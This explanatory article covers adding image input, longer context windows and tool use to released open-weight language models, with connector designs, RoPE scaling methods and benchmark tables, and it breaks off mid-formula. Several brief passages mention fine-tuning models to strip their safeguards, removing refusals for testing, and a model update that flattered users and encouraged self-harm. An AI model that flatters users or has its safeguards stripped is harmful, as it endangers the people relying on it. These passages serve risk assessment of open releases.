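# Adding vision, long context and tool use to released language models

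## Released text models and the configuration an assessment covers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, among others, have published open-weight large language models. Many of these models could handle only text at release. Outsiders have since modified such models to accept images, process longer documents, call outside tools, and control a computer or a robot. An ability added after release is a retrofit, and the released language model it is added to is the backbone.

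Retrofits such as vision, long context and tool use make it harder to judge a release. A developer tests one version of a model before publishing it, but the people who download it can build versions that the developer never tested.

### How a language model processes text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. The rest of the network operates only on vectors, whether or not they came from words, so a component can add image input to a model that has only processed text by turning a picture into suitable vectors of the right length.

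The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to relate the tokens to one another. It computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every token. The attention weight from token i to an earlier token j is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer scales these weights to add up to 1 and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

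The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The prompt, any attached documents, tool results and the model's own output all have to fit inside it. In standard attention each token is compared with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of the text's length. A text of 128,000 tokens requires about 256 times as many comparisons as one of 8,000.

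Weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the embedding table and in each layer's matrices that training adjusts. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights in 1.51 terabytes of files, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. That is two bytes per weight. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them, so about 40 billion weights are active for any one token. This design saves computation but not memory, because the machine must still hold every expert.

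Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the training software has to store several extra numbers for each one, so large models need a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B can be 4,096 by 16 and A can be 16 by 4,096. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, and B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The builder can share B and A as a small separate file or add their product permanently to W.

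### What a release contains

A typical release consists of the weight files, a description of the architecture, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a template for laying out conversations, a licence, and a model card with test results. It rarely includes the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of downloads going to models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Developers who retrofit a released model can manage without the original data, since the weights and architecture are enough to resume training.

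Developers often encourage people to modify their released models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends the company's own training library to people who want to tune the model further. NVIDIA (2026) offers tools for fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning with its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, while Meta's terms limit commercial use. A licence can make a modification unlawful, but it doesn't technically prevent it.

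A developer cannot take back a model's files once it has released them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on.

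The same paper lists other controls that a developer gives up. A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also publish filters alongside open weights, but a user who runs the model can leave the filters out.

### Five text-only releases

The table lists what each developer released, before anyone outside had changed it.

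| Model | Released | Input | Context window (tokens) | Training for tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Text | 4,096 | None reported |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | Text | 8,192 | None reported |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Text | 131,072 | Web browsing, Python, function calling |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | Text | 1 million | Function calling, coding agents |
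| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 2026 | Text | 1 million | Function calling, agent tasks |

Function calling means producing output in a fixed format that a program can carry out as a call to a tool. The context window grew about 240-fold between Llama 2 and GLM-5.2. Outsiders had to add long context and tool use to the Llama models, but the 2026 releases come with both, and developers now train models for tool use. All five models accept only text as released, though outsiders have since added image input to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

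### The assessed configuration

The assessed configuration is the version of a model that was tested before release, together with everything in the test that affected what the model could do. It has six parts:

- Input types. Tests of a text-only model cannot cover a harmful request inside a picture, or a task that depends on seeing a screen.
- Context length. The relevant figure is the length that testers used, which may be far below the maximum. Performance also varies within the window. On a test that asks a model to find several facts in a million tokens, Mozilla lists 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger sibling of V4 Flash, and 89% for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.
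- Tools. A model with a web browser or a command line can complete tasks that the same model could only describe in a chat.
- Scaffold. This is the software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. Meta used its own scaffold, Muse Code, when it had Muse Spark Open operate a video-editing program from start to finish.
- Refusal behaviour. A model that declines a dangerous request gives the tester little idea of how well it could have carried the request out. Testers can remove the refusals first, as OpenAI did in its risk tests of gpt-oss.
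- Elicitation effort. Elicitation is the work that testers put into bringing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, repeated attempts, longer reasoning or extra training.

Elicitation is easy to overlook because published scores are usually listed under the model's name alone. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the firm's general index, and the "max" in the title is the reasoning setting. GLM-5.2 produced about 43,000 tokens per task in those tests, compared with 26,000 for its predecessor GLM-5.1, according to figures Willison quotes. The same weights might well have scored lower with a cap on output.

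The developer of a closed model can keep the public system close to the one it tested, because it runs both. Mozilla notes that the scores for two closed models in its comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for the whole deployed system, including fallbacks. An open-weight developer controls all six parts only during testing.

### Three kinds of retrofit

Retrofits differ in what they do to the released weights, and that determines how much of the developer's testing still applies.

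Some builders only write new software around unchanged weights. They connect the model to a search engine or a command line, describe the tools in the prompt, and feed the results back in. This takes no training, only enough hardware to run the model or an account with a company that hosts it. The network computes the same thing for a given prompt as it did in the developer's tests. But it now receives different prompts, which include web pages and error messages, and its output has different consequences because a program carries it out.

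Other builders keep the backbone frozen, with its weights as released, and attach a small new part that they train, usually to add image input. A network called a vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and a small trained network called a connector converts those vectors into the backbone's input space. As long as the backbone stays frozen, a prompt without an image goes through the original network and gets the original output probabilities, so the developer's text results still hold for text-only prompts. Those results are weak evidence about prompts that contain images, because the connector's vectors may be far from any the backbone received in training.

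Builders can also change the weights, through full fine-tuning or LoRA. LoRA counts as a weight change even though the original matrices survive and the correction is stored in a separate file, because W + BA replaces W for every prompt, including plain text. None of the developer's results automatically carry over to a model changed in either way. Casper and colleagues point to several studies in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe as released. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

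A builder who wants a model to operate a computer may attach a vision encoder, fine-tune the backbone on recordings of people clicking through programs, and write a scaffold that takes screenshots. The fine-tuning alone means that an assessor has to treat the result as a model with changed weights.

### The position in late 2026

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, data and small applications. The site's latest survey is the Fall 2026 edition of Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), whose figures the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million public models, up from the roughly 2 million that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. More than 170,000 of them derive from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

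A derivative is a model built from another model. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate the total would reach about 175,000 by the end of November, so the two counts agree. In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported Alibaba's own, much higher figure of more than 300,000, which may include copies on other sites.

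Neither number is a count of retrofits. Many derivatives are quantised copies, which add no new ability but store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The August report lists Unsloth, an account that publishes such copies and versions ready for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Most uploads are also rarely downloaded. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. An assessor tracking only the modified versions that people use would have far fewer than 3 million to examine, though still tens of thousands.

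Software retrofits are mostly missing from these counts because they leave no new weights to upload. The applications that Hugging Face hosts provide some evidence of them. Agents, tools and connections built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools, made up about 20% of the new applications that the site could classify between January and September 2026, up from 3% in 2024.

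The backbones are also strong. According to the fall survey, leading open models reach the scores of comparable closed models two to five months later. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same agent scaffold, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. The gap was far wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

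Many leading models are now released with abilities that outsiders used to add. In October 2026, Meta published Muse Spark Open, a natively multimodal model, meaning that it trained on images and text together from the start of pretraining. It has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens. It also takes video and audio, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026). On the same day, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a smaller model with 120 billion weights that combines tool use with text, image, document and video input. Its context window is also a million tokens, according to gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026). Developers of models like these can test image input and tool use before release.

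Some of the best open models are still text-only. GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, and took second place on a leaderboard for building websites. Willison had assumed that a model needed to see images to build websites well. Z.ai kept its vision models in a separate family and did not publish the weights of the most recent one, GLM-5V-Turbo. It later released *GLM-5.3*, whose model page lists only text generation, and *GLM-5.3-Flash*, whose page includes sample code that passes the model a photograph.

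## Adding image input by training a connector

To add image input to a text-only backbone, builders usually take a vision encoder that another developer has released and train a connector between it and the backbone. Some then fine-tune the backbone too. In 2023, this took academic researchers about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. By 2026, companies and hobbyists were doing it with backbones of hundreds of billions of weights, without changing any of those weights.

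### From pixels to input vectors

The software first resizes the image and cuts it into square patches. One version of CLIP, a vision encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches of 14 by 14. Each side of the image is 336 / 14 = 24 patches long, so the image has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers.

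The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes all 576 vectors through its own attention layers. Each vector can take in information from all the others, so the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the animal around it. The large version of CLIP outputs 1,024 numbers for each patch.

These vectors are of no use to the backbone yet. Its embeddings have a different length, 4,096 numbers in a typical model with 7 billion weights, and the numbers in them carry different information. The connector deals with both problems. The simplest connector is a single matrix W:

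H = W · Z

Z has one column of 1,024 numbers for each patch. W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. The result H has one column of 4,096 numbers for each patch. Many later connectors are small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply two matrices with a simple nonlinear function g between them: H = W₂ · g(W₁ · Z).

The software looks up the embeddings for the words of the prompt and inserts the image vectors, which are the columns of H, at the image's position. The backbone then applies the same attention to image vectors and word embeddings. Each image vector takes up one token of the context window, so Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens fits seven images of this size, with 64 tokens left for text.

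To train the connector, the builder needs examples that each consist of an image, an instruction and a correct answer. If the answer has N tokens, x_1 to x_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | image, instruction, x_1, …, x_(i−1))

The loss counts only the tokens of the answer, and it is low when the backbone gives each correct token a high probability. The training software adjusts W after calculating how a small change to each of its numbers would alter the loss. This calculation traces the change through every layer of the backbone, so the machine has to hold the whole backbone in memory and run it at every step, even when the backbone is frozen and the connector is tiny.

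### LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, April 2023) introduced LLaVA, which used this design. Its connector, a single matrix, joined CLIP to Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned for conversation.

In the first stage of training, the researchers froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained W on 595,000 captioned pictures. Each example paired a request for a brief description of the picture with the caption as the correct answer. In the second stage, they trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 longer instruction examples.

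There was no large collection of conversations about pictures, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate one. The version they used accepted only text, so for each photograph they gave it human-written captions and the names and coordinates of the objects, and asked it to answer as if it were looking at the picture. This produced 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that need several steps of reasoning.

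They also used GPT-4 to grade LLaVA's answers against answers that GPT-4 had produced from written descriptions of the same pictures. LLaVA's score was 85.1% of GPT-4's when it was trained on all the instruction examples, and 21.5% when it was trained on none. GPT-4 had also written LLaVA's training answers, which probably raised LLaVA's scores but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, also attributes most of LLaVA's abilities to the instruction examples and little to its architecture.

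The captioning stage also mattered. Skipping it lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 90.9% to 85.8%. Training the backbone in the second stage may have mattered less. According to the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), training only the connector on the instruction examples was enough for a chat demonstration, though it took longer.

LLaVA made some basic errors. For example, when asked whether a fridge in an image contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it answered yes, but the fridge held strawberries and yogurt in other flavours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches" and misses how the parts relate to each other.

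Later in 2023, the same group released an improved model, LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). They replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP, moved from 224-pixel to 336-pixel images and added public datasets of questions with short answers. On eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the first training stage took roughly 6 hours with 558,000 examples, and the second took roughly 20 hours with 665,000.

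They made the changes one at a time, so their results show how much each one helped. On MME, a test of perception that uses yes/no questions, adding a single dataset of short-answer questions raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 809.6 to 1,197.0, whereas replacing the matrix with an MLP raised it from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. On MM-Vet, which tests conversation about images, the largest gain, from 31.1 to 36.1, came from increasing the backbone from 7 billion to 13 billion weights. The group also found that they could discard up to 75% of the training examples at random without significantly reducing performance.

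### Query-based connectors and cross-attention layers

LLaVA's connector outputs one vector per patch, so a higher-resolution image takes up more of the context window. A query-based connector outputs the same number of vectors for any image. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called the Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 trained query vectors. It gathers information from the image using the same attention calculation as a language model, but the queries come from the trained vectors, while the keys and values come from the image. A final matrix converts the 32 outputs to the length of the backbone's embeddings. For a 224-pixel image, CLIP outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, which the Q-Former reduces to 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers.

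The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, far more than LLaVA's matrix, and needed far more data. Li and colleagues trained it on 129 million images. It first learned to pick out the visual information that goes with a caption, with no language model attached, and then to pass that information to the backbone. Training the largest version took less than nine days on 16 A100s. The backbone and the encoder stayed frozen throughout, so BLIP-2 is an early example of the approach builders used with GLM-5.2 in 2026. MiniGPT-4, also from 2023, uses a Q-Former too.

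The LLaVA group argued that the simpler connector works better. Their model had 7 billion weights and was trained on only part of the data used for InstructBLIP, a 14-billion-weight successor to BLIP-2. It scored higher than InstructBLIP on all three tests they used, including 29.6 against 25.6 on MM-Vet. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connector, because the group also fine-tuned their model's backbone, while InstructBLIP's stayed frozen. When asked to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, InstructBLIP answered only "yes". The group blames this partly on the frozen backbone, and thinks the Q-Former was too small to control the length of the backbone's answers.

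Cross-attention avoids placing image vectors among the words at all. The builder inserts new layers between the backbone's existing ones, and each of them adds visual information to the text vectors:

x ← x + tanh(α) · A(x, Z)

Here x is the vector of a text token, Z is the encoder's output, and A is an attention step in which x supplies the query and Z supplies the keys and values. The trained number α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. DeepMind's Flamingo used this method in 2022, and Meta later chose cross-attention for Llama 3.2 Vision. Images take up no room among the text tokens, but the new layers are large. Flamingo had 10.2 billion trained parameters, 54 times as many as BLIP-2, but scored lower (56.3% against 65.0%) on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs.

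### Frozen backbones in 2026

Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses, set out to add image input to GLM-5.2 without affecting its performance on text. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes how its engineers took the vision encoder from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and trained only a new connector. According to Baseten's model card, *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the connector has 49.5 million parameters, less than 0.01% of the number in the backbone. An image can use up to 4,096 tokens.

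The engineers began with 66,000 public images paired with questions and answers, and went through the set twice. The connector improved little for about 900 steps of 64 examples each. Then the loss fell sharply, which Baseten interprets as the point when the backbone became able to use the image vectors. The loss fell this way only when the training answers were short. The engineers suspect that long descriptions keep the loss high however good the connector is, because GLM-5.2 would have worded them differently.

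Short answers caused the model to stop reasoning before it answered questions about images, although GLM-5.2 does so for text. The engineers restored the reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward. The first four batches, of 512 examples each, contained no reasoning. One answer in the fifth batch did, and after that update reasoning became steadily more common. The connector was still the only part being trained, so the backbone must already have been able to reason, and the connector only had to produce image vectors that triggered it.

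The backbone's knowledge of the world also carried over. The model correctly named Stephen Hawking from a photograph in 26% of attempts, although his name appears nowhere in the training data. Its other common guesses were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer.

Others have copied the method. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-NVFP4*, a480 credits Baseten and connects the same Kimi encoder to DeepSeek V4 Flash for WebBrain, a project that builds agents for web browsers. The connector was trained on 100,000 examples. Its 40,119,040 parameters are all in one normalisation layer and two linear layers. The normalisation layer rescales the 1,152 numbers that the encoder outputs for each patch. The connector then joins each block of 2 × 2 patches into one vector of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers and passes it through the linear layers.

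| Part of the connector | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 1,152 scales + 1,152 offsets | 2,304 |
| First linear layer | 4,608 × 4,608 weights + 4,608 offsets | 21,238,272 |
| Second linear layer | 4,608 × 4,096 weights + 4,096 offsets | 18,878,464 |
| Total | | 40,119,040 |

Baseten's connector differs only in the last layer, which outputs 6,144 numbers to fit GLM-5.2. The same calculation gives 49,558,272 parameters. DeepSeek's own image version of V4 Flash has a similar layout, with an encoder and a two-layer connector that have about half a billion parameters between them, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, vLLM's guide to running the model.

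A competing retrofit of GLM-5.2 uses the vision encoder from Google's Gemma 4 and a connector of about 94 million parameters. Its model card, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, warns that GLM-5.2's own conversation template replaces any image with a note that the model cannot see images, so users have to change a setting before the model can receive them. autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b* adds the same kind of connector to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. umans-ai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* uses cross-attention to connect the encoder of the newer Kimi K3 to an updated V4 Flash, and text-only requests skip the added layers.

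All five retrofits keep the backbone frozen. An assessor can check this for a particular download by comparing file fingerprints, as a480 did for all 54 backbone files. Text performance is still worth testing because these models run on modified software. a480 had not finished that test when the model card was published. autotrust reports 97.5% on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as evidence that text ability survived.

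Few people seem to use these files so far. Hugging Face showed 24 downloads in a month for the Baseten version described here, 8 for a480's model and 2 for autotrust's.

### What the training costs

The cheapest documented case is *gpt-oss-vl-exp*, a weekend project that gave gpt-oss-20b image input for about $20, which covered about seven hours on an A100, including every failed attempt. An AI coding agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash wrote the program for another 40 cents. At the project's hourly GPU rate, the 208 GPU-hours that LLaVA-1.5 needed would cost about $600.

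Vincent Kaufmann, an independent developer, trained another version of gpt-oss-20b for three and a half days on a $3,999 desktop machine. In his model card, *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision Preview (Proof of Concept)* (2026), he asks for donations and estimates that finishing the job would cost about $500 in rented GPU time, and that doing the same for gpt-oss-120b would cost $2,000.

Neither Baseten nor a480 gives a cost for the larger retrofits. The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to cost because the hardware must be big enough to hold the backbone. Baseten's model takes up 757 GB and needs eight of NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs just to run. a480 also had to train on a less compressed copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash than the one in the finished package, because the software for the compressed format cannot pass gradients back to the connector.

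### Benchmark scores

Most of these builders tested their models on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images in 30 subjects. Its validation set has 900 questions. Baseten used the harder *MMMU-Pro* (2024), which offers ten possible answers to each question and, in half of the test, shows the question only inside the image. The final score is the average of the two halves. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU but 51.9% on MMMU-Pro (54.0% and 49.7% on the two halves).

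The table also includes a Shanghai AI Laboratory model built on gpt-oss-20b, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *InternVL3.5*. They trained every weight in the encoder, connector and backbone on 116 million samples, about 250 billion tokens of text and images, then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Retrofit | Backbone | Trained parts | MMMU (validation) | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
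| Baseten | GLM-5.2 | Connector | Not reported | 55% |
| *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* | GLM-5.2 | Connector | 52.0% | Not reported |
| umans-ai | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Cross-attention layers | 54.56% | Not reported |
| a480 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Connector | Not reported | Not reported |
| autotrust | gpt-oss-120b | Connector | 43.7% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | All weights | 72.6% | Not reported |

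Baseten's 55% on MMMU-Pro is probably a much better result than GLM-5.2-VL's 52.0% on an easier test. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the easier test, but its average on MMMU-Pro is slightly below Baseten's score. Baseten compares its model with Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Baseten's model and GLM-5.2-VL use the same frozen backbone, so the difference must come from the encoder, the connector or the training. Reinforcement learning is one possible cause, but nobody has published a test that separates these factors.

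The 2.6-point gap between GLM-5.2-VL and the umans-ai model is not evidence that cross-attention beats a connector, because chance alone can move a score on 900 questions by about three points either way.

Wang and colleagues' gpt-oss model scored 29 points higher than autotrust's with a backbone about a sixth of the size, a gap far too large to be chance. At least in this pair, full training on a huge dataset produced a model that uses images much better than one made by training a connector on a frozen model. umans-ai's comparisons suggest the same. Its retrofit of a 284-billion-weight model scored about as well on MMMU as Pixtral 12B (52.5%) and below Qwen2.5-VL-7B (58.6%), two small models whose developers trained them for images. The backbone, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is capable enough that its reasoning is unlikely to be the weak point, so the problem is probably the visual information that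 reaches it.

These scores may overstate how much the retrofitted models gain from images, because a strong text model can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the words alone. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ScienceQA questions without the pictures, it got 82.7% right. None of the builders reports the backbone's MMMU score with the images removed.

### Does the method fail on mixture-of-experts models?

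GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and gpt-oss are all mixture-of-experts models. Kaufmann wrote in *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision*, a forum post about his project, that training only the connector "completely fails" on such models. He had followed the LLaVA method with a frozen gpt-oss-20b and got incoherent text. His explanation is that the router, the part of each layer that decides which experts process a token, has only handled text and so sends image vectors to unsuitable experts. He got usable descriptions after he applied LoRA to the backbone.

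The GLM-5.2 result contradicts the general claim. Baseten trained only the connector, and the model scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, which it could not have done if it misrouted every image. GLM-5.2-VL and autotrust's gpt-oss-120b are also counterexamples.

The weekend project is the most direct test because it used the same backbone as Kaufmann. Its first stage trained only a connector, and the loss fell from 7.52 to 1.13 in 1,250 steps. This means the probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 3. The model then discussed a parallelogram using its corner labels, which appeared only in the image.

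Kaufmann's run must have failed for some narrower reason. Baseten's experience suggests that the training data may have been the cause, since Baseten's connector learned only from short answers, while the standard LLaVA data includes long descriptions. Kaufmann has not published enough about the failed run to confirm this or rule it out.

He was right, though, that routing needs attention, because DeepSeek V4 Flash chooses some experts by looking up a token's ID number, and an image vector has none. a480 worked around this by assigning image positions IDs from a fixed set of 64. DeepSeek's later V4.1 Flash, which accepts images, gives every image position the same ID, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

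Changing the backbone can also help once the connector works. The weekend project added LoRA in a second stage, and the model then correctly identified a map of the United States. Without LoRA, it had invented a place and begun repeating itself. Accuracy on the project's test stayed at around 40% in both stages, but 24 questions are too few to detect anything except a large improvement.

### Limits that the builders report

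These models have the most trouble with small text and exact positions. a480 lists fine text, small objects and controls, and GUI grounding (finding the point on a screen that matches an instruction) as weaknesses. These weaknesses matter for a model meant to help operate a browser. umans-ai warns of inconsistent results when reading very small text or locating things in an image. GLM-5.2-VL cannot output boxes or points, though its makers consider it good at reading documents and screenshots.

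Resolution explains part of this. a480's training images took up at most 512 tokens, or 2,048 patches. At 14 by 14 pixels per patch, that is about 400,000 pixels, a fifth of a full HD screen. If a full HD screenshot were shrunk to fit, an icon 20 pixels wide would end up about 9 pixels wide, which is less than one patch. The LLaVA group found that splitting a large image into tiles and encoding each one separately improved the recognition of detail and reduced invented content. Tiling also adds tokens, and the connector still needs training examples with questions about small details.

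Gaps in the training data cause other errors. The weekend project's model, trained mostly on diagrams, called an orange cat a pig or a rabbit and described an orange sunset as blue. GLM-5.2-VL's descriptions of anime, illustrations and abstract art may be unreliable, according to its makers. Kaufmann's model, which had completed 22% of its planned training, invents objects and miscounts. a480 advises against relying on its model alone for any safety-critical automation.

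## Extending the context window

Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens has little room for long documents or more than a few images. The limit comes from how Meta trained the model. None of the weight matrices depends on the length of the text, so Llama 2 will still run on longer text, but its output turns to nonsense. In 2023, outsiders extended the window to about 128,000 tokens with a few hundred steps of extra training. Most of their methods change only the calculation that encodes each token's position.

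### Rotary position embedding

Most open-weight language models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations, or heads, side by side, and each head has its own short query and key vectors. RoPE splits these vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position m, pair d turns through the angle mθ_d:

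(x, y) → (x cos mθ_d − y sin mθ_d, x sin mθ_d + y cos mθ_d)

θ_d = b^(−2d/D)

Here D is the length of the head's vectors, and b is a constant called the base, which is 10,000 in Llama 2. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, D is 128, so each vector has 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63.

Because RoPE rotates queries and keys in the same way, the attention score between positions m and n depends on the distance between them and not on where they are in the text:

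score = Σ |q_d| |k_d| cos((m − n)θ_d + φ_d)

The sum runs over all the pairs, and φ_d is the angle between the query's pair and the key's pair before rotation. The score is therefore a sum of 64 waves. The wavelength of each one is the number of tokens it takes for the pair to make a full turn:

λ_d = 2π / θ_d = 2π · b^(2d/D)

In Llama 2, the wavelength is 6.3 tokens for pair 0 and about 54,400 for pair 63. Pair 0 turns 652 times over a text of 4,096 tokens, while the 18 slowest pairs do not complete a full turn.

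### Why unseen positions break a model

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, tested Meta's original LLaMA, which has a window of 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a set of books, the 7-billion-weight model's perplexity rose from 7.2 with 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 with 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's.

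LLaMA failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was at position 2,900, so it was not simply ignoring the distant tokens and carrying on with the nearby ones.

The researchers' explanation is that training controls the sum of waves only at the distances it covers. When they fitted such sums to random points, the curves stayed between about −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048, but reached values beyond 8,000 at greater distances. Because attention weights grow exponentially with the score, a single score that large takes nearly all the weight away from the nearby tokens. The figure of 8,000 is only an illustration, because the curves came from random numbers and not from LLaMA's own queries and keys.

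The slow pairs are the main source of trouble. A pair that made only a fifth of a turn in training reaches new angles as soon as the text gets longer than the training text, whereas a pair that made many full turns has already passed through every angle.

Newer models can fail more gradually. Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has a trained range of 40,960 tokens. The model worked until about 70,000 tokens, and then its loss climbed steadily. The loss averaged 7.3 over the last 20,000 tokens of a 160,000-token text, which is worse than the 6.45 it would have been from guessing by the frequency of each token, with no context.

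Fine-tuning on longer texts without changing RoPE extends the context window slowly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA this way for more than 10,000 steps, which increased its usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

### From position interpolation to YaRN

Several of the faster remedies began as pseudonymous posts on Reddit and GitHub. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) later gave the first full account of them. Two of its authors appear to be the people who posted as bloc97 and emozilla, since the paper's contact addresses are "bloc" and "emozilla".

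Position interpolation came first, in June 2023. The developer kaiokendev described it in a blog post about stretching LLaMA from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues at Meta arrived at it independently. If L is the original window and L′ the new one, the scale factor is s = L′/L, and the method replaces each position m with

m′ = m / s

All positions now fall inside the trained range, though most are fractions. Chen and colleagues proved that the attention score at a position between two trained ones stays close to a linear interpolation of their scores. The bound they derived is about 600 times smaller than the one for positions outside the range. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, their models could retrieve a five-digit number from anywhere in a window of up to 32,768 tokens.

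Position interpolation worsened performance on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% when its context window was extended to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7% at 32,768. The method slows all 64 pairs equally, including the fast ones that separate neighbouring tokens, which makes the order of nearby words harder to detect.

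bloc97 addressed this in a Reddit post the same month with NTK-aware scaling. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which predicts that they struggle to pick up fine detail when their inputs contain no fast-changing components. The method leaves positions alone and raises the base:

b′ = b · s^(D/(D−2))

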